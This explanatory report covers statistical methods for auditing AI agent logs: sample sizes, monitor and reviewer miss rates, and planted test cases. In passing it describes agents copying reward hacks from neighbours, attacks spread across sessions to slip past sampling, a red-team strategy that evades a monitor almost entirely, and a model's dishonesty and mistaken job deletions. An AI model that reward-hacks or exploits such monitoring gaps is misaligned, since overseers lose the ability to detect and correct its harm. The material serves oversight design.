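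Even reading every run would establish the harm rate only for past runs. If all 1,000,000 runs were clean, the 95% upper bound on the agent's underlying harm rate would still be about three in a million. At that rate, another million runs would have a 95% chance of containing at least one harmful run.

The same arithmetic applies to software that must almost never fail. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), certifying a failure rate below one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. The paper instead proposes proving mathematically that the program cannot fail on most of its inputs and sampling only the rest. If the unproved inputs make up a share *w* of use, the number of runs needed is multiplied by *w*. When *w* is 2%, it falls from three billion to 60 million.

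A company can do something similar with permissions. Suppose that controls outside the agents' reach allowed only 20,000 of the million runs to send files out of the company. To rule out ten or more leaks, the team would need to review about 5,200 of those 20,000 runs and find no leaks, compared with 259,000 from the whole log. To rule out even one leak, it would need to review 19,000. These smaller samples are enough only if the controls worked, because they provide no evidence about files that the other 980,000 runs might have sent out through an unknown route to the internet.

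For the most serious harms, then, a company has to rely mainly on preventing the action or on automated checks of every run. Reviewers can still use a sample of logs to check some of what those measures depend on, such as whether the permissions recorded in the logs match the ones the company thought it had set.

### When the sample contains harm

Suppose the team reads 3,000 runs and one of them is harmful. The usual bound for this case comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It asks for the rate at which a sample would have only a 5% chance of containing so few harmful runs. With one finding, "so few" means zero or one, so the bound is the *p* that solves

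(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The first term is the chance of no harmful runs, and the second is the chance of exactly one. For *k* findings, the left-hand side has *k* + 1 terms, one for each number of harmful runs from zero to *k*. With no findings, the equation reduces to the clean-sample formula.

| Harmful runs found | Approximate upper bound | Bound for a sample of 3,000 | Harmful runs this allows in 1,000,000 | Sample needed to bring the bound down to 0.1% |
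|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 0.10% | about 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 0.16% | about 1,580 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 0.21% | about 2,100 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 0.26% | about 2,580 | about 7,750 |

One finding raises the bound by more than half, but the audit is still useful. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies trained by reinforcement learning, gives a similar table for a failure limit of 5% at 90% confidence. A policy needs 45 trials if it never fails, 77 if it fails once, 105 if it fails twice and 132 if it fails three times. Three failures in 132 trials is an observed rate of 2.3%, which only just passes the test even though it is less than half the limit.

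Finding a harmful run also gives the company a lower bound above zero, which a clean sample never can. One harmful run in 3,000 implies, at 95% confidence, that the log contains at least about 17 harmful runs per million. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled a language model's answers to a single prompt. At a low setting for randomness they saw no harmful answers, and the lower bound stayed at zero however many samples they drew. At a higher setting they saw four, and the bounds jumped each time one appeared. They then steered the model towards harmful answers and added up the exact probabilities of those they found, which gave a lower bound without relying on random sampling to produce a harmful answer. This method requires the model's word-by-word probabilities, so it doesn't work for a log of finished runs.

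An audit that allows further reading after a finding needs a sequential test, like the ones election auditors use. Without one, a team with one finding might read another 1,740 runs and apply the one-finding bound as though it had planned to read 4,740 from the start. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, this second chance to pass raises the probability of a wrong approval from 5% to about 7.6%.

If the company fixes the cause of a harm it found, it still can't simply ignore the finding and go back to the 3/*n* bound. Suppose the sample of 3,000 runs contains three harmful ones, each of a different kind, and the company fixes all three causes. If there are thousands of kinds of harm, all of them very rare, it has removed almost none of the danger. The Good–Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next run contains a kind of harm nobody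 has seen. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the sample size. Here the estimated chance is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is no lower than the harm rate observed before the fixes.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper bound that stays valid even if the developer checks it after every test. On a dataset of real coding-agent sessions, it was tighter than bounds built on the older estimator. The method suits a company that can reliably fix whatever it finds. When the sample contains no harmful actions, the method cannot improve on the rule of three, because every kind of harm is then unseen and the chance of an unseen kind equals the harm rate.

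### Planning for a likely pass

An audit that allows no findings usually rejects an agent with half the permitted harm rate, as the election comparison showed, and it often rejects much safer agents too. At a true rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the 0.1% threshold, the chance that all 2,995 runs are clean is 0.9998^2995, or 55%, so the audit would reject the agent about 45% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent needs a true harm rate of about one twenty-eighth of the threshold. This ratio is nearly the same for any low threshold.

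The remedy is to read more runs and allow a few findings. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the calculation for systems that decide whether an AI model's output is reliable enough to use. For a given sample size, the planner finds the largest number of errors at which the Clopper–Pearson bound is still within the limit. The planner then assumes a true error rate and calculates the chance of seeing no more than that number of errors. For the log audit with a threshold of 0.1%, this gives the following plans.

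| True harm rate | Chance of passing with 2,995 runs and no findings allowed | Smallest plan with at least an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% | about 4,740 runs, at most 1 harmful |
| 0.02% | 55% | about 6,290 runs, at most 2 harmful |
| 0.05% | 22% | about 19,400 runs, at most 12 harmful |
| 0.08% | 9% | roughly 140,000 runs, at most about 120 harmful |

All these plans have the same 5% risk of approving an agent whose harm rate is at the limit. Reading more logs makes an agent with a lower rate less likely to fail by chance. The number of logs needed rises steeply as the true rate approaches the limit, and Priye and colleagues found the same pattern at higher error rates. With a limit of 10% and 50 groups to certify, each group needed 450 examples for an 80% chance of passing when the true error rate was 5%, and 13,407 when it was 9%.

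When many groups are certified separately, the sample needed per group grows much more slowly than the number of groups. With a true error of 5%, moving from one group to 50 raised the sample required for each from 179 to 450. A company with 50 types of agent could limit its overall risk of a wrong certification to 5% by allowing each type a risk of 0.1%. It would then need 6,905 clean runs per type to rule out a 0.1% harm rate, a little over twice the number needed for a single type at 5% risk. Because every type needs its own sample, the total is about 345,000 runs.

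If the team can read only 3,000 runs, the company may do better to make a weaker claim. If it decided before drawing the sample to allow up to three findings, it could claim a harm rate below 0.26%, and an agent with a true rate of 0.05% would pass 93% of the time, compared with 22% if the company allowed none.

Planning a review also requires a guess at the true rate, and a poor guess can waste much of the effort. Priye and colleagues tested this for dividing an AI system's traffic into groups for certification. A planner that knew the true error rates certified about 16 percentage points more of the traffic than an even split did. One that relied directly on estimates from limited data gained only half a point over the even split. For log audits, last month's findings are a reasonable starting point, but a single month in which reviewers found no harmful actions is compatible with any rate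 from zero to the upper bound.

If a company wants to rule out a rate of harm slightly above an agent's background rate, the number of runs required grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap takes about four times as many runs. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, gives an extreme case in which simulated robots came too close to each other in 45% of trials. Ruling out a rate of 46% would take about 22,942 trials on average, but the plan allowed for 40. Singh also notes that a tighter test strengthens only the claim about behaviour during the assessment, and an adversary can wait until the assessment is over.

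### How much evidence a clean sample carries

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures how far a clean sample should change someone's mind, which an upper bound does not show. It compares two possible harm rates and calculates how much more likely a clean result is under the lower one. Suppose the team wants to know whether a change to the agent has halved its harm rate, and 3,000 runs are all clean. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean sample had a 5% chance under the higher rate and a 22% chance under the lower, so the result favours the lower rate by a factor of about 4.5. If the choice is between 0.01% and 0.005%, the chances are 74% and 86%, and the factor is only 1.16. In this second case, someone who began at even odds would be only about 54% sure of the lower rate.

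The rarer the harm, the less a clean sample reveals about it. Kaur proves that for any limit on the number of trials, there is a threshold harm rate below which no clean result can reach a chosen strength of evidence. With 100,000 trials, the threshold is about 0.0014% if a clean result need only double the odds in favour of a halved rate. For a team that reads 3,000 runs, the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.046%. For harms rarer than the threshold, Kaur advises looking for other evidence instead of asking for larger tests of this kind.

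How strong the evidence should be depends on the consequences of a mistake. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and considers deploying an unsafe system a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, so the regulator needs a result that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a given harm rate from half that rate then takes 915 clean trials at 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. The rule of three requires only about a third as many, so an audit that just meets the rule's 95% standard can still be too weak for the decision.

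Kaur's paper criticizes clean results but also shows that they can be informative. Its comparisons are between a given harm rate and half that rate. In a test of 520 prompts, a 1% rate should produce about five harmful answers, so finding none is informative: it is 1.4 times as strong evidence as finding exactly one. The two results are equally informative at a rate of about 0.13%, and at 0.001% one harmful answer is over 250 times as strong evidence as none. For a sample of 3,000, the two results are equally informative at about 0.023%.

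Kaur's figures are for test prompts, and log review has an advantage over these. A clean test is weak evidence about real use if the test seldom includes the kinds of requests that are dangerous. Runs drawn at random from a company's own log are representative of that log, though not necessarily of next month's work. A team that reads 3,000 runs also has slightly more data than the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined, which had 2,100 prompts.

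Splitting a harmful task into steps can give a much lower bound on success from a small number of failed attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses tests from 2024 in which two early Gemini models attempted a four-step task. The testers started each model ten times at the beginning of every step, and each model failed all forty of its attempts. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would give an upper bound on success of 8.8%, at the paper's 97.5% confidence. Because the model has to succeed at all four steps, the bound for a single uninterrupted pass is 8.8% to the fourth power, or about 0.006%.

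The bound over repeated attempts depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If each failure sends it back to the start, the forty clean results limit its chance of ever finishing to less than 1% over at least 169 attempts at individual steps, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results establish that limit for only 10 attempts. Keeping the chance below 0.01% over a million attempts requires about 1,200 clean results in the first case and about 16 million in the second. An agent that can leave files or notes for its later runs is closer to the second case.

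The multiplication also assumes that success at one step doesn't raise the chance of success at the next above what was estimated from the tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the tests cannot check this. If one hidden factor, such as a skill the agent either has or lacks, determines the outcome of every step, the bound goes back to 8.8%.

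## Choosing what to sample: single actions, whole runs or groups of runs

The sample sizes in the previous section are numbers of whole runs. A review team could instead sample individual actions or groups of related runs. Because harmful actions tend to occur together, this choice affects what the team can conclude from a clean sample and how much it has to read.

### Actions and runs

Suppose each of the million runs contains 30 actions, or 30 million in all. If the team reviews 3,000 actions at random and finds no harmful ones, it can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of actions are harmful. That still allows for 30,000 harmful actions. They could all fall in the same 1,000 runs, which is 0.1% of runs, or each could fall in a different run, which would make 3% of runs harmful. The rate of harmful runs may therefore be up to 30 times the rate per action that a company quotes.

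Few teams would draw actions this way, because a reviewer usually needs the surrounding steps to judge an action. Deleting a folder, for example, is harmless if the user asked for it. Drawing 100 runs and reading all 30 actions in each is more natural. This also gives 3,000 actions, but they are not independent observations, because an agent that misreads its instructions early in a run is likely to act on the same mistake several times.

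How many steps a safety violation lasts depends on the kind of harm. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which tests AI models that control robots, found that when a robot pushed a nearby object out of place, the object typically stayed there for more than 40 consecutive control steps, while a burst of excessive force typically lasted one to four. If reviewers counted each step as a separate violation, they would typically count a single push more than 40 times.

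### The design effect

Survey statisticians correct for this kind of repetition with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of observations from each cluster, and *ρ* is the intracluster correlation, the share of variation in the outcome that lies between clusters. *ρ* is 0 when actions from the same run are no more alike than actions from different runs, and 1 when all actions in a run have the same outcome. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

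With 30 actions per run and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2, or 6.8. The 3,000 actions then provide only as much information as about 440 independent ones, and the upper bound on the rate of harmful actions rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%.

| Correlation within runs | Design effect | Effective sample from 3,000 actions in 100 runs | Approximate upper bound on the action rate |
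|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.05 | 2.45 | 1,224 | 0.24% |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 441 | 0.68% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 3.0% |

Even a small correlation within clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the clusters are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives the example of 1,000 observations per cluster and a correlation of only 0.01, for which the design effect is about 11. If the team read three agent runs of 1,000 actions each, the 3,000 actions would be equivalent to roughly 270 independent actions under this formula. But three clean runs are compatible with as many as 63% of all runs being harmful.

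Runs also vary in length. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives a version of the formula for clusters of unequal size. It replaces *m* with the average cluster size multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their average. If runs average 30 actions with a standard deviation of 60, the design effect at a correlation of 0.2 is 30.8. The 3,000 actions then provide as much information as about 97 independent actions, fewer than the number of runs, because a few very long runs supply most of the 3,000.

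### Why the formula is only approximate for rare harm

The design effect measures how much clustering widens the margin of error around an average. Interpreting a clean sample instead requires the probability that none of the 100 runs would contain any harm. That probability depends on how many runs the harmful actions are spread over, which the correlation alone does not determine.

When harm is rare and every harmful run contains the same number of harmful actions, the design effect equals that number. A correlation of 0.2 in runs of 30 actions corresponds to about seven harmful actions in each harmful run. But the correlation would also be 0.2 if 80% of harmful actions occurred alone and 20% occurred in runs where all 30 actions were harmful. The harm would then be spread across many more runs, so reviewers would be more likely to find it. One hundred clean runs would count as about 2,400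 independent actions, and the upper bound would be 0.12% instead of 0.68%.

For a known correlation, the formula is cautious because it gives close to the worst case. But the company doesn't know the correlation. A sample with no harmful actions contains no information about how such actions cluster, and a figure borrowed from another kind of error is a guess. Stevenson reports that values between 0 and 0.05 are typical for non-communicable diseases in animals and that values above 0.4 are uncommon. If a company assumed a correlation of 0.05 and the true value was 0.5, its bound would be about six times too low.

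Counting runs instead of actions avoids having to guess how correlated the actions within a run are. One hundred clean runs, drawn at random, bound the share of harmful runs at about 3%, however harmful actions are distributed within runs. This is equivalent to assuming the highest possible correlation. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that if all the subjects in a cluster are identical, there is no advantage in measuring more than one.

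Sampling whole runs requires more reading than sampling single actions. Ruling out a harm rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs, or about 90,000 actions at 30 actions per run. If runs contain several thousand actions, a company might prefer to cut every log into blocks of, say, 100 consecutive actions and sample at random from all the blocks. This gives a valid bound on the share of harmful blocks, provided a reviewer can recognise the harm from a single block.

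The same correction can apply to runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model, between repeated attempts at the same task from GAIA, a test of general agent abilities. These figures are for task success, and harmful actions may be correlated differently. If the figures applied to harm, a team that drew 300 tasks and read ten runs of each would have the equivalent of only about 380 to 800 runs. A team that drew 3,000 runs singly from the whole inventory would have the full 3,000, because the bound for a fixed inventory requires a random draw but does not require the runs to be independent of each other.

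### Run length and the harm rate

A rate per run also has a weakness, because longer runs offer more chances for harm. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, tested ten combinations of AI model and agent software on 210 tasks, recording every tool call, file access and message between agents. The number of violations rose with the number of actions. The tasks deliberately included tempting files and tools that the agents were not allowed to use, so the violation rates are probably much higher than in ordinary work, but the link with length is likely to hold there too.

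If each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, about 0.03% of runs with 30 actions will be harmful, compared with 3% of runs with 3,000. A company that bounds the share of harmful runs in a month of short tasks can't apply that bound to a month of long ones, even if the agent hasn't changed. It should publish the distribution of run lengths alongside the bound.

Dividing by the number of actions does not solve this, because harm can also change how long a run lasts. *MetaAct* (2026) describes an agent without safety constraints that often ended its run within a step or two of making an error. It took 220 actions in 20 runs, while versions with constraints kept going and took 625. If both had made exactly one violation in each of 20 runs, the rate per action would have been 9.1% without constraints and 3.2% with them. *MetaAct* therefore uses the share of runs with a violation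 as its main measure.

### Harm that no single action or run reveals

A reviewer who reads one action at a time will miss some harm. An agent might read a customer's address in one step and paste it into a public document twenty steps later. Neither step looks wrong alone. In other cases, the rule that makes an action harmful appears much earlier in the log. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 completed unsafely was 11.4 percentage points higher when the agent had to recover a safety rule from a long history than when the task stated the rule explicitly. A reviewer who read only the final steps would also have missed the rule.

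Reading the whole run solves this, unless the harm extends over several runs. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website, which could be a test of the site or part of a click farm that defrauds advertisers. *Magnet* (2026) lists a login page, code for sending email and a fragment of chemistry as things that become incriminating only when combined with others, and the user may have obtained those in different sessions. Averaging a suspicion score over all of a user's sessions doesn't help much, because most sessions are innocent and dilute the signal.

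Random sampling of single runs is nearly useless for detecting harms spread over several runs. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) presents a benchmark in which 26 attacks consist of 109 messages, roughly four per attack, scattered over about 1,100 sessions. If an attack's four messages are in four different sessions, a team that reads a random 10% of sessions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reading them all. If a harm is split over two runs, a team that reads a random 3,000 of a million runs has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of reading both.

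The alternative is to draw whole groups of related runs, such as all the runs for one customer or on one code repository. Suppose the million runs form 50,000 groups of 20. To show that fewer than 0.1% of groups are harmful, the team would have to read about 2,900 groups, or 58,000 runs. With a budget of 3,000 runs, it could read 150 groups, and if all were clean it could only rule out a rate above about 2%, or roughly 1,000 harmful groups.

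Where groups differ in size, the team can draw runs at random and read every run in each drawn run's group. Larger groups are more likely to be drawn, so the bound applies to the share of runs that belong to harmful groups. If 150 draws lead only to clean groups, the team can say that at most about 2% of runs belong to harmful groups.

Sampling groups of runs depends on grouping the right runs together. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (*AGENT-RISK*, 2026) point out that agents can affect each other through common memory, budgets or tools. In their experiments, tests that started each run from a clean state mispredicted what happened when live runs shared a workspace. A company that groups runs by customer will miss harm that two agents working for different customers carry out through a shared folder. Broader groups catch more of these connections but leave fewer groups to sample. If every agent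 uses the same memory, all the runs form one group, and reviewers would have to read the whole log to rule out harm spread across runs.

### When an agent keeps its progress between runs

An agent that leaves files, notes or passwords for later runs can also carry out a harmful task in stages. The reanalysis of Gemini tests by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, described in the previous section, can be used to calculate how much this adds to the risk. It models a task as a series of milestones that the agent must pass in order, and a failed attempt at any milestone sends the agent back to its last save point. Without save points the agent has to start over, but with one after every milestone it loses only the failed attempt.

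The forty failures in those tests are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every milestone. The limits of 169 and 10 attempts come from counting the ways in which an agent with that rate could finish:

- **No save points.** The agent has to succeed four times in a row, which has a probability of about 0.006% for any particular sequence of four attempts. In 169 attempts there are 166 places where such a sequence could start, so the total chance of finishing stays just under 1%.
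- **A save point after every milestone.** The agent finishes once any four attempts have succeeded. The chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the record supports a 1% limit for only ten attempts.

The paper's general formula also covers agents that save only part of their progress. With a single save point after the second milestone, the risk stays within the 1% limit for 20 attempts, compared with 10 for an agent that keeps all its progress and 169 for one that keeps none. As long as the risk is small, doubling the number of attempts doubles it for an agent that always starts over, but multiplies it by up to 16 for an agent that keeps its progress through four milestones. In the paper's other worked examples, wiping all progress after a failure multiplies the permitted number of attempts by between 2 and about 7,200.

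If a company gives every run a fresh workspace and cancels any passwords the agent obtained, the same test results support far more runs. If it lets agents keep a long-term memory, it should treat all the runs that share that memory as one unit, both in testing and when sampling logs for review.

The model can also be used to choose which milestones to test. Some stretches between save points are so short that an agent with many attempts will almost certainly get through them, so tests there add little. The most efficient plan divides the tests equally among the milestones in the stretches that remain hard.

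These results fail if success at one milestone makes success at the next more likely, or if the agent can find a shortcut past a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and others (2024), who found that estimates built up from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

### Harm that spreads between agents

Agents that read each other's work can pick up harmful behaviour from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions told them to report such problems and forbade writing code to fit the test, so an agent that wrote such code counted as cheating.

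Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see whether cheating would spread. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Each network included one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

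The comparison between neighbours could partly reflect other things they shared, but Vaid's smaller experiments controlled what each agent saw and also found a large effect. Adding one teammate's cheat, marked as accepted, to the shared record raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for the model used in the networks, and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1. Catching cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated.

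It is uncertain how far this applies to other harms. All the network agents used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and none of them cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested in teams, never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test every time. Writing code to fit a faulty test is much less serious than stealing data. Still, the results are good evidence that harmful runs can cluster within teams, so a company should not assume they are spread evenly through its logs.

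Clustering affects how reviewers should sample. Suppose the million runs come from about 3,900 teams of 256, and that harm has spread to 30% of the runs in 13 of those teams, making about 1,000 harmful runs. A random sample of 3,000 single runs has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful run, the same as if the harmful runs were scattered. If the reviewers spend the same effort reading every run from 12 randomly chosen teams, they have only about a 4% chance of including an affected team. Sampling whole teams is therefore worthwhile only for harm that a reviewer could not recognise in a single run.

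When a random draw turns up a harmful run, the reviewers should also read the runs connected to it. If harm spread as it did in Vaid's networks, two or three of a cheater's six neighbours would be cheating too. These extra cases add to the count of known harmful runs, but the team should leave them out of the upper-bound calculation because it did not find them at random.

Clustering also weakens predictions about future runs. A fully clean log bounds the rate of harm in future runs at about three in a million, but this assumes that runs are independent. If harm spreads within teams, the independent unit is the team, and the company has seen only 3,900 teams. The same log then allows for about three affected teams in the next million runs, or about 230 harmful runs at a 30% infection rate.

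## Harm that monitors and reviewers miss

The bounds so far assume that reviewers recognise every harmful run they read. In practice, reviewers miss some, and an AI monitor, often followed by a second filter, selects the logs they read. A company can estimate how much harm goes undetected by reading a random sample of the logs the monitor did not flag and by testing its reviewers on logs it knows to be harmful.

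### From monitor to reviewer

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 examples, half of them harmful. It measured each model's miss rate, the share of harmful cases it failed to flag, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flagged. Sensitivity, also called recall, is 100% minus the miss rate. Models with lower miss rates mostly had higher false alarm rates.

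When harm is rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce too many flags to review. Suppose 200 of the million runs are harmful and the monitor flags 10,000 runs, including 180 of the harmful ones. It catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags only about 1% of the harmless ones, yet 98% of its flags are false alarms. The team cannot read 10,000 logs, so a second filter, usually another AI model, discards 95% of them and passes on 500. If the filter keeps 80% of the harmful runs it receives, and the reviewers recognise 80% of those they read, the losses are as follows.

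| Stage | Runs it receives | Harmful runs among them | Harmful runs it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 1,000,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Second filter | 10,000 | 180 | 36 |
| Reviewers | 500 | 144 | about 29 |

The company detects about 115 of the 200 harmful runs. The whole pipeline's sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 58%, much lower than the 90% the company might quote for its monitor. Most of the missed runs triggered an alarm that the filter or a reviewer then dismissed.

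Multiplying the three figures is valid only if the company measures each stage on harmful runs that the previous stage passed on. A filter tested on other transcripts could do better or worse on the runs this monitor flags.

Reviewers who start from an AI-written summary of a run can also miss whatever the summary leaves out. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The trial was about research decisions, so the figure does not carry over to log review, but it is a reason to test reviewers under their actual working conditions.

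### Sampling what the monitor did not flag

Lawyers have a similar problem when one side in a lawsuit has to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions. Software sorts the documents, and people read mainly those it marks as likely to be relevant. To check the software, the lawyers read a random sample of the documents it rejected. This check, called an elusion test, estimates the elusion rate, which is the share of rejected documents that are relevant.

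In the running example, the monitor left 990,000 runs unflagged. The team draws 3,000 of these at random, reads them and recognises no harm. With perfect reviewers, the 95% upper bound would be 0.1%, or about 990 runs. But if reviewers recognise only 80% of the harmful runs they read, a drawn run counts as a finding only when it is harmful and the reviewer notices. If the true rate is *p*, that happens with probability 0.8*p*, so the bound is the *p* that solves

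(1 − 0.8*p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

This puts the upper bound on 0.8*p* at about 0.1%, so the bound on *p* is about 0.125%, or some 1,240 runs. In general, the bound on *p* is the ordinary bound divided by the reviewers' sensitivity. To bring it back to 0.1%, the team would have to read about 3,740 clean runs at 80% sensitivity, or 5,990 at 50%.

The same division works if the team recognises some harm. With one finding in 3,000 runs, the ordinary bound is 0.16% and the corrected one is about 0.2%. Reviewers can also mistake a harmless run for a harmful one, but this is easier to deal with because a colleague can check each finding.

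A second reviewer lowers the bound more by reading new runs than by rereading the first reviewer's. If two people read the same 3,000 runs and their misses are independent, together they recognise 96% of the harm, and the bound falls from 0.125% to 0.104%. If they each read a different 3,000 runs, it falls to 0.062%. Double reading does show how often reviewers disagree, and frequent disagreement suggests that their sensitivity may be low.

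A low elusion rate can show that undetected harm is rare, but not that the monitor catches most of the harm. In a lawsuit, a low rate often does mean that the software found most of the relevant documents, because they are fairly common. If it found 50,000 relevant documents and at most 0.1% of the 950,000 it rejected are relevant, it missed at most 950 and found at least 98% of the total. In the agent log, the team knows of 115 harmful runs, and a clean elusion sample of the size used here still allows for another 1,240 among the unflagged runs. The pipeline could have missed more than 90% of the harmful runs.

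The elusion test also leaves out the 9,500 flagged runs that the second filter discarded, which nobody has read. In the example, 36 of them are harmful, or about 0.4%, compared with 0.002% of the unflagged runs. If the team reads 300 of the discarded runs at random, it has a 60% chance of recognising at least one harmful run, compared with 5% from reading its 3,000 unflagged runs. If all 300 appear clean, at most about 117 of the 9,500 are harmful, at 95% confidence and 80% sensitivity. For a company with a second filter, this is probably the useful check that requires the least reading.

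### Measuring sensitivity with planted cases

A company can test whether its reviewers recognise 80% of harmful runs by planting known harmful logs among the ones they read and counting how many they catch. If it plants five and the reviewers catch four, the best estimate of their sensitivity is 80%, but reviewers with a sensitivity of 50% would do at least as well 19% of the time. The company therefore needs a lower limit on sensitivity as well as an upper limit on harm.

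The final bound can now fail if the random sample happened to contain unusually few harmful actions, or if the reviewers happened to catch unusually many of the planted cases. To keep the total risk of failure within 5%, the company can allow 2.5% for each. The calculation then has three steps.

1. **Random sample.** Let *q* be the rate of harmful runs that these reviewers would recognise. Solving (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.025 gives an upper bound on *q* of about 0.123%.
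2. **Planted cases.** The lower limit is the sensitivity *s* at which reviewers would have a 2.5% chance of catching at least four out of five. Solving 5*s*⁴(1 − *s*) + *s*⁵ = 0.025 gives about 28%.
3. **Division.** Dividing 0.123% by 0.284 gives an upper bound of about 0.43%, or some 4,290 runs.

The bound is about three and a half times higher than when the company assumed a sensitivity of 80%. Planting more cases lowers the bound quickly at first.

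| Planted cases caught | Lower limit on sensitivity | Upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful runs this allows in 990,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 28% | 0.43% | about 4,290 |
| 8 of 10 | 44% | 0.28% | about 2,740 |
| 16 of 20 | 56% | 0.22% | about 2,160 |
| 40 of 50 | 66% | 0.19% | about 1,840 |
| 80 of 100 | 71% | 0.17% | about 1,720 |

Increasing the planted cases from 5 to 20 roughly halves the bound and gives the team 15 more logs to read. The team would have to read another 3,000 logs to halve the bound by enlarging the random sample instead.

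The company can split the 5% unevenly, but it must choose the split before it sees any results. With five planted cases, an even split is close to the best choice. With 100, allowing 4% for the random sample and 1% for the planted cases lowers the bound from 0.17% to about 0.155%.

Planted cases measure sensitivity properly only if reviewers cannot tell them from ordinary logs. Airport X-ray machines deal with this by superimposing images of weapons on the scans of passengers' bags. In a log audit, someone other than the reviewer has to check the cryptographic hashes, because a planted log would not match the sealed inventory. Planted cases should also be rare, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. A reviewer who sees a planted case every hour will probably be more alert than one who hasn't seen any harm for a month.

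Pistillo and colleagues suggest a similar test for managers who approve decisions that AI agents propose. The company would deliberately include some flawed proposals and publish the share that the managers reject.

### Anthropic's published figures

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) contains the most detailed public test of such a pipeline. Two monitors read all of some internal traffic and a sample of the rest. One reads what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and the other also reads the instructions and earlier steps. The results below are for the version of the second monitor in use at the time.

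| Test transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Transcripts that staff made for an internal exercise | 5 of 5 |
| Hidden side tasks from the SHADE-Arena benchmark, by agents that reason at length | 97% |
| Successful side tasks from Minimal-LinuxBench | 93% |
| Difficult cases from MonitorBench | 87% |
| Medium-effort attacks by a METR tester, counted by strategy | 7.5 of 10 |
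| Internal transcripts of reckless or risky behaviour | 5 of 7 |
| The METR tester's best attack strategy | about 0% |

The monitor that reads only the agent's own output flagged 96% to 97% of SHADE-Arena transcripts but only 72% of a set of single synthetic responses. These results vary too much to summarise with one number, and a company that quoted only the first few rows of the table could claim near-perfect detection. The row that looks closest to real misbehaviour has only seven transcripts, and catching five of them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a sensitivity as low as 34%.

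The monitor that also reads the instructions and earlier steps has its own filter, which discards 95% of that monitor's flags. A researcher then receives summaries of about 30 transcripts a week. Anthropic tested this filter by inserting the five transcripts from the staff exercise into a day's traffic, and the filter passed four of them. At 95% confidence, this again means a sensitivity of at least 34% for transcripts like these. Anthropic ran no such test on the other monitor's filter, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring how many harmful transcripts the new versions discard.

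The filter has also dropped real incidents. The model twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake, and the monitor flagged both exchanges, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filter is aimed at more dangerous behaviour, though it would have liked to see these cases too. The pipeline did surface several of the most serious things the model did during the same period, as well as some dishonesty nobody had otherwise noticed.

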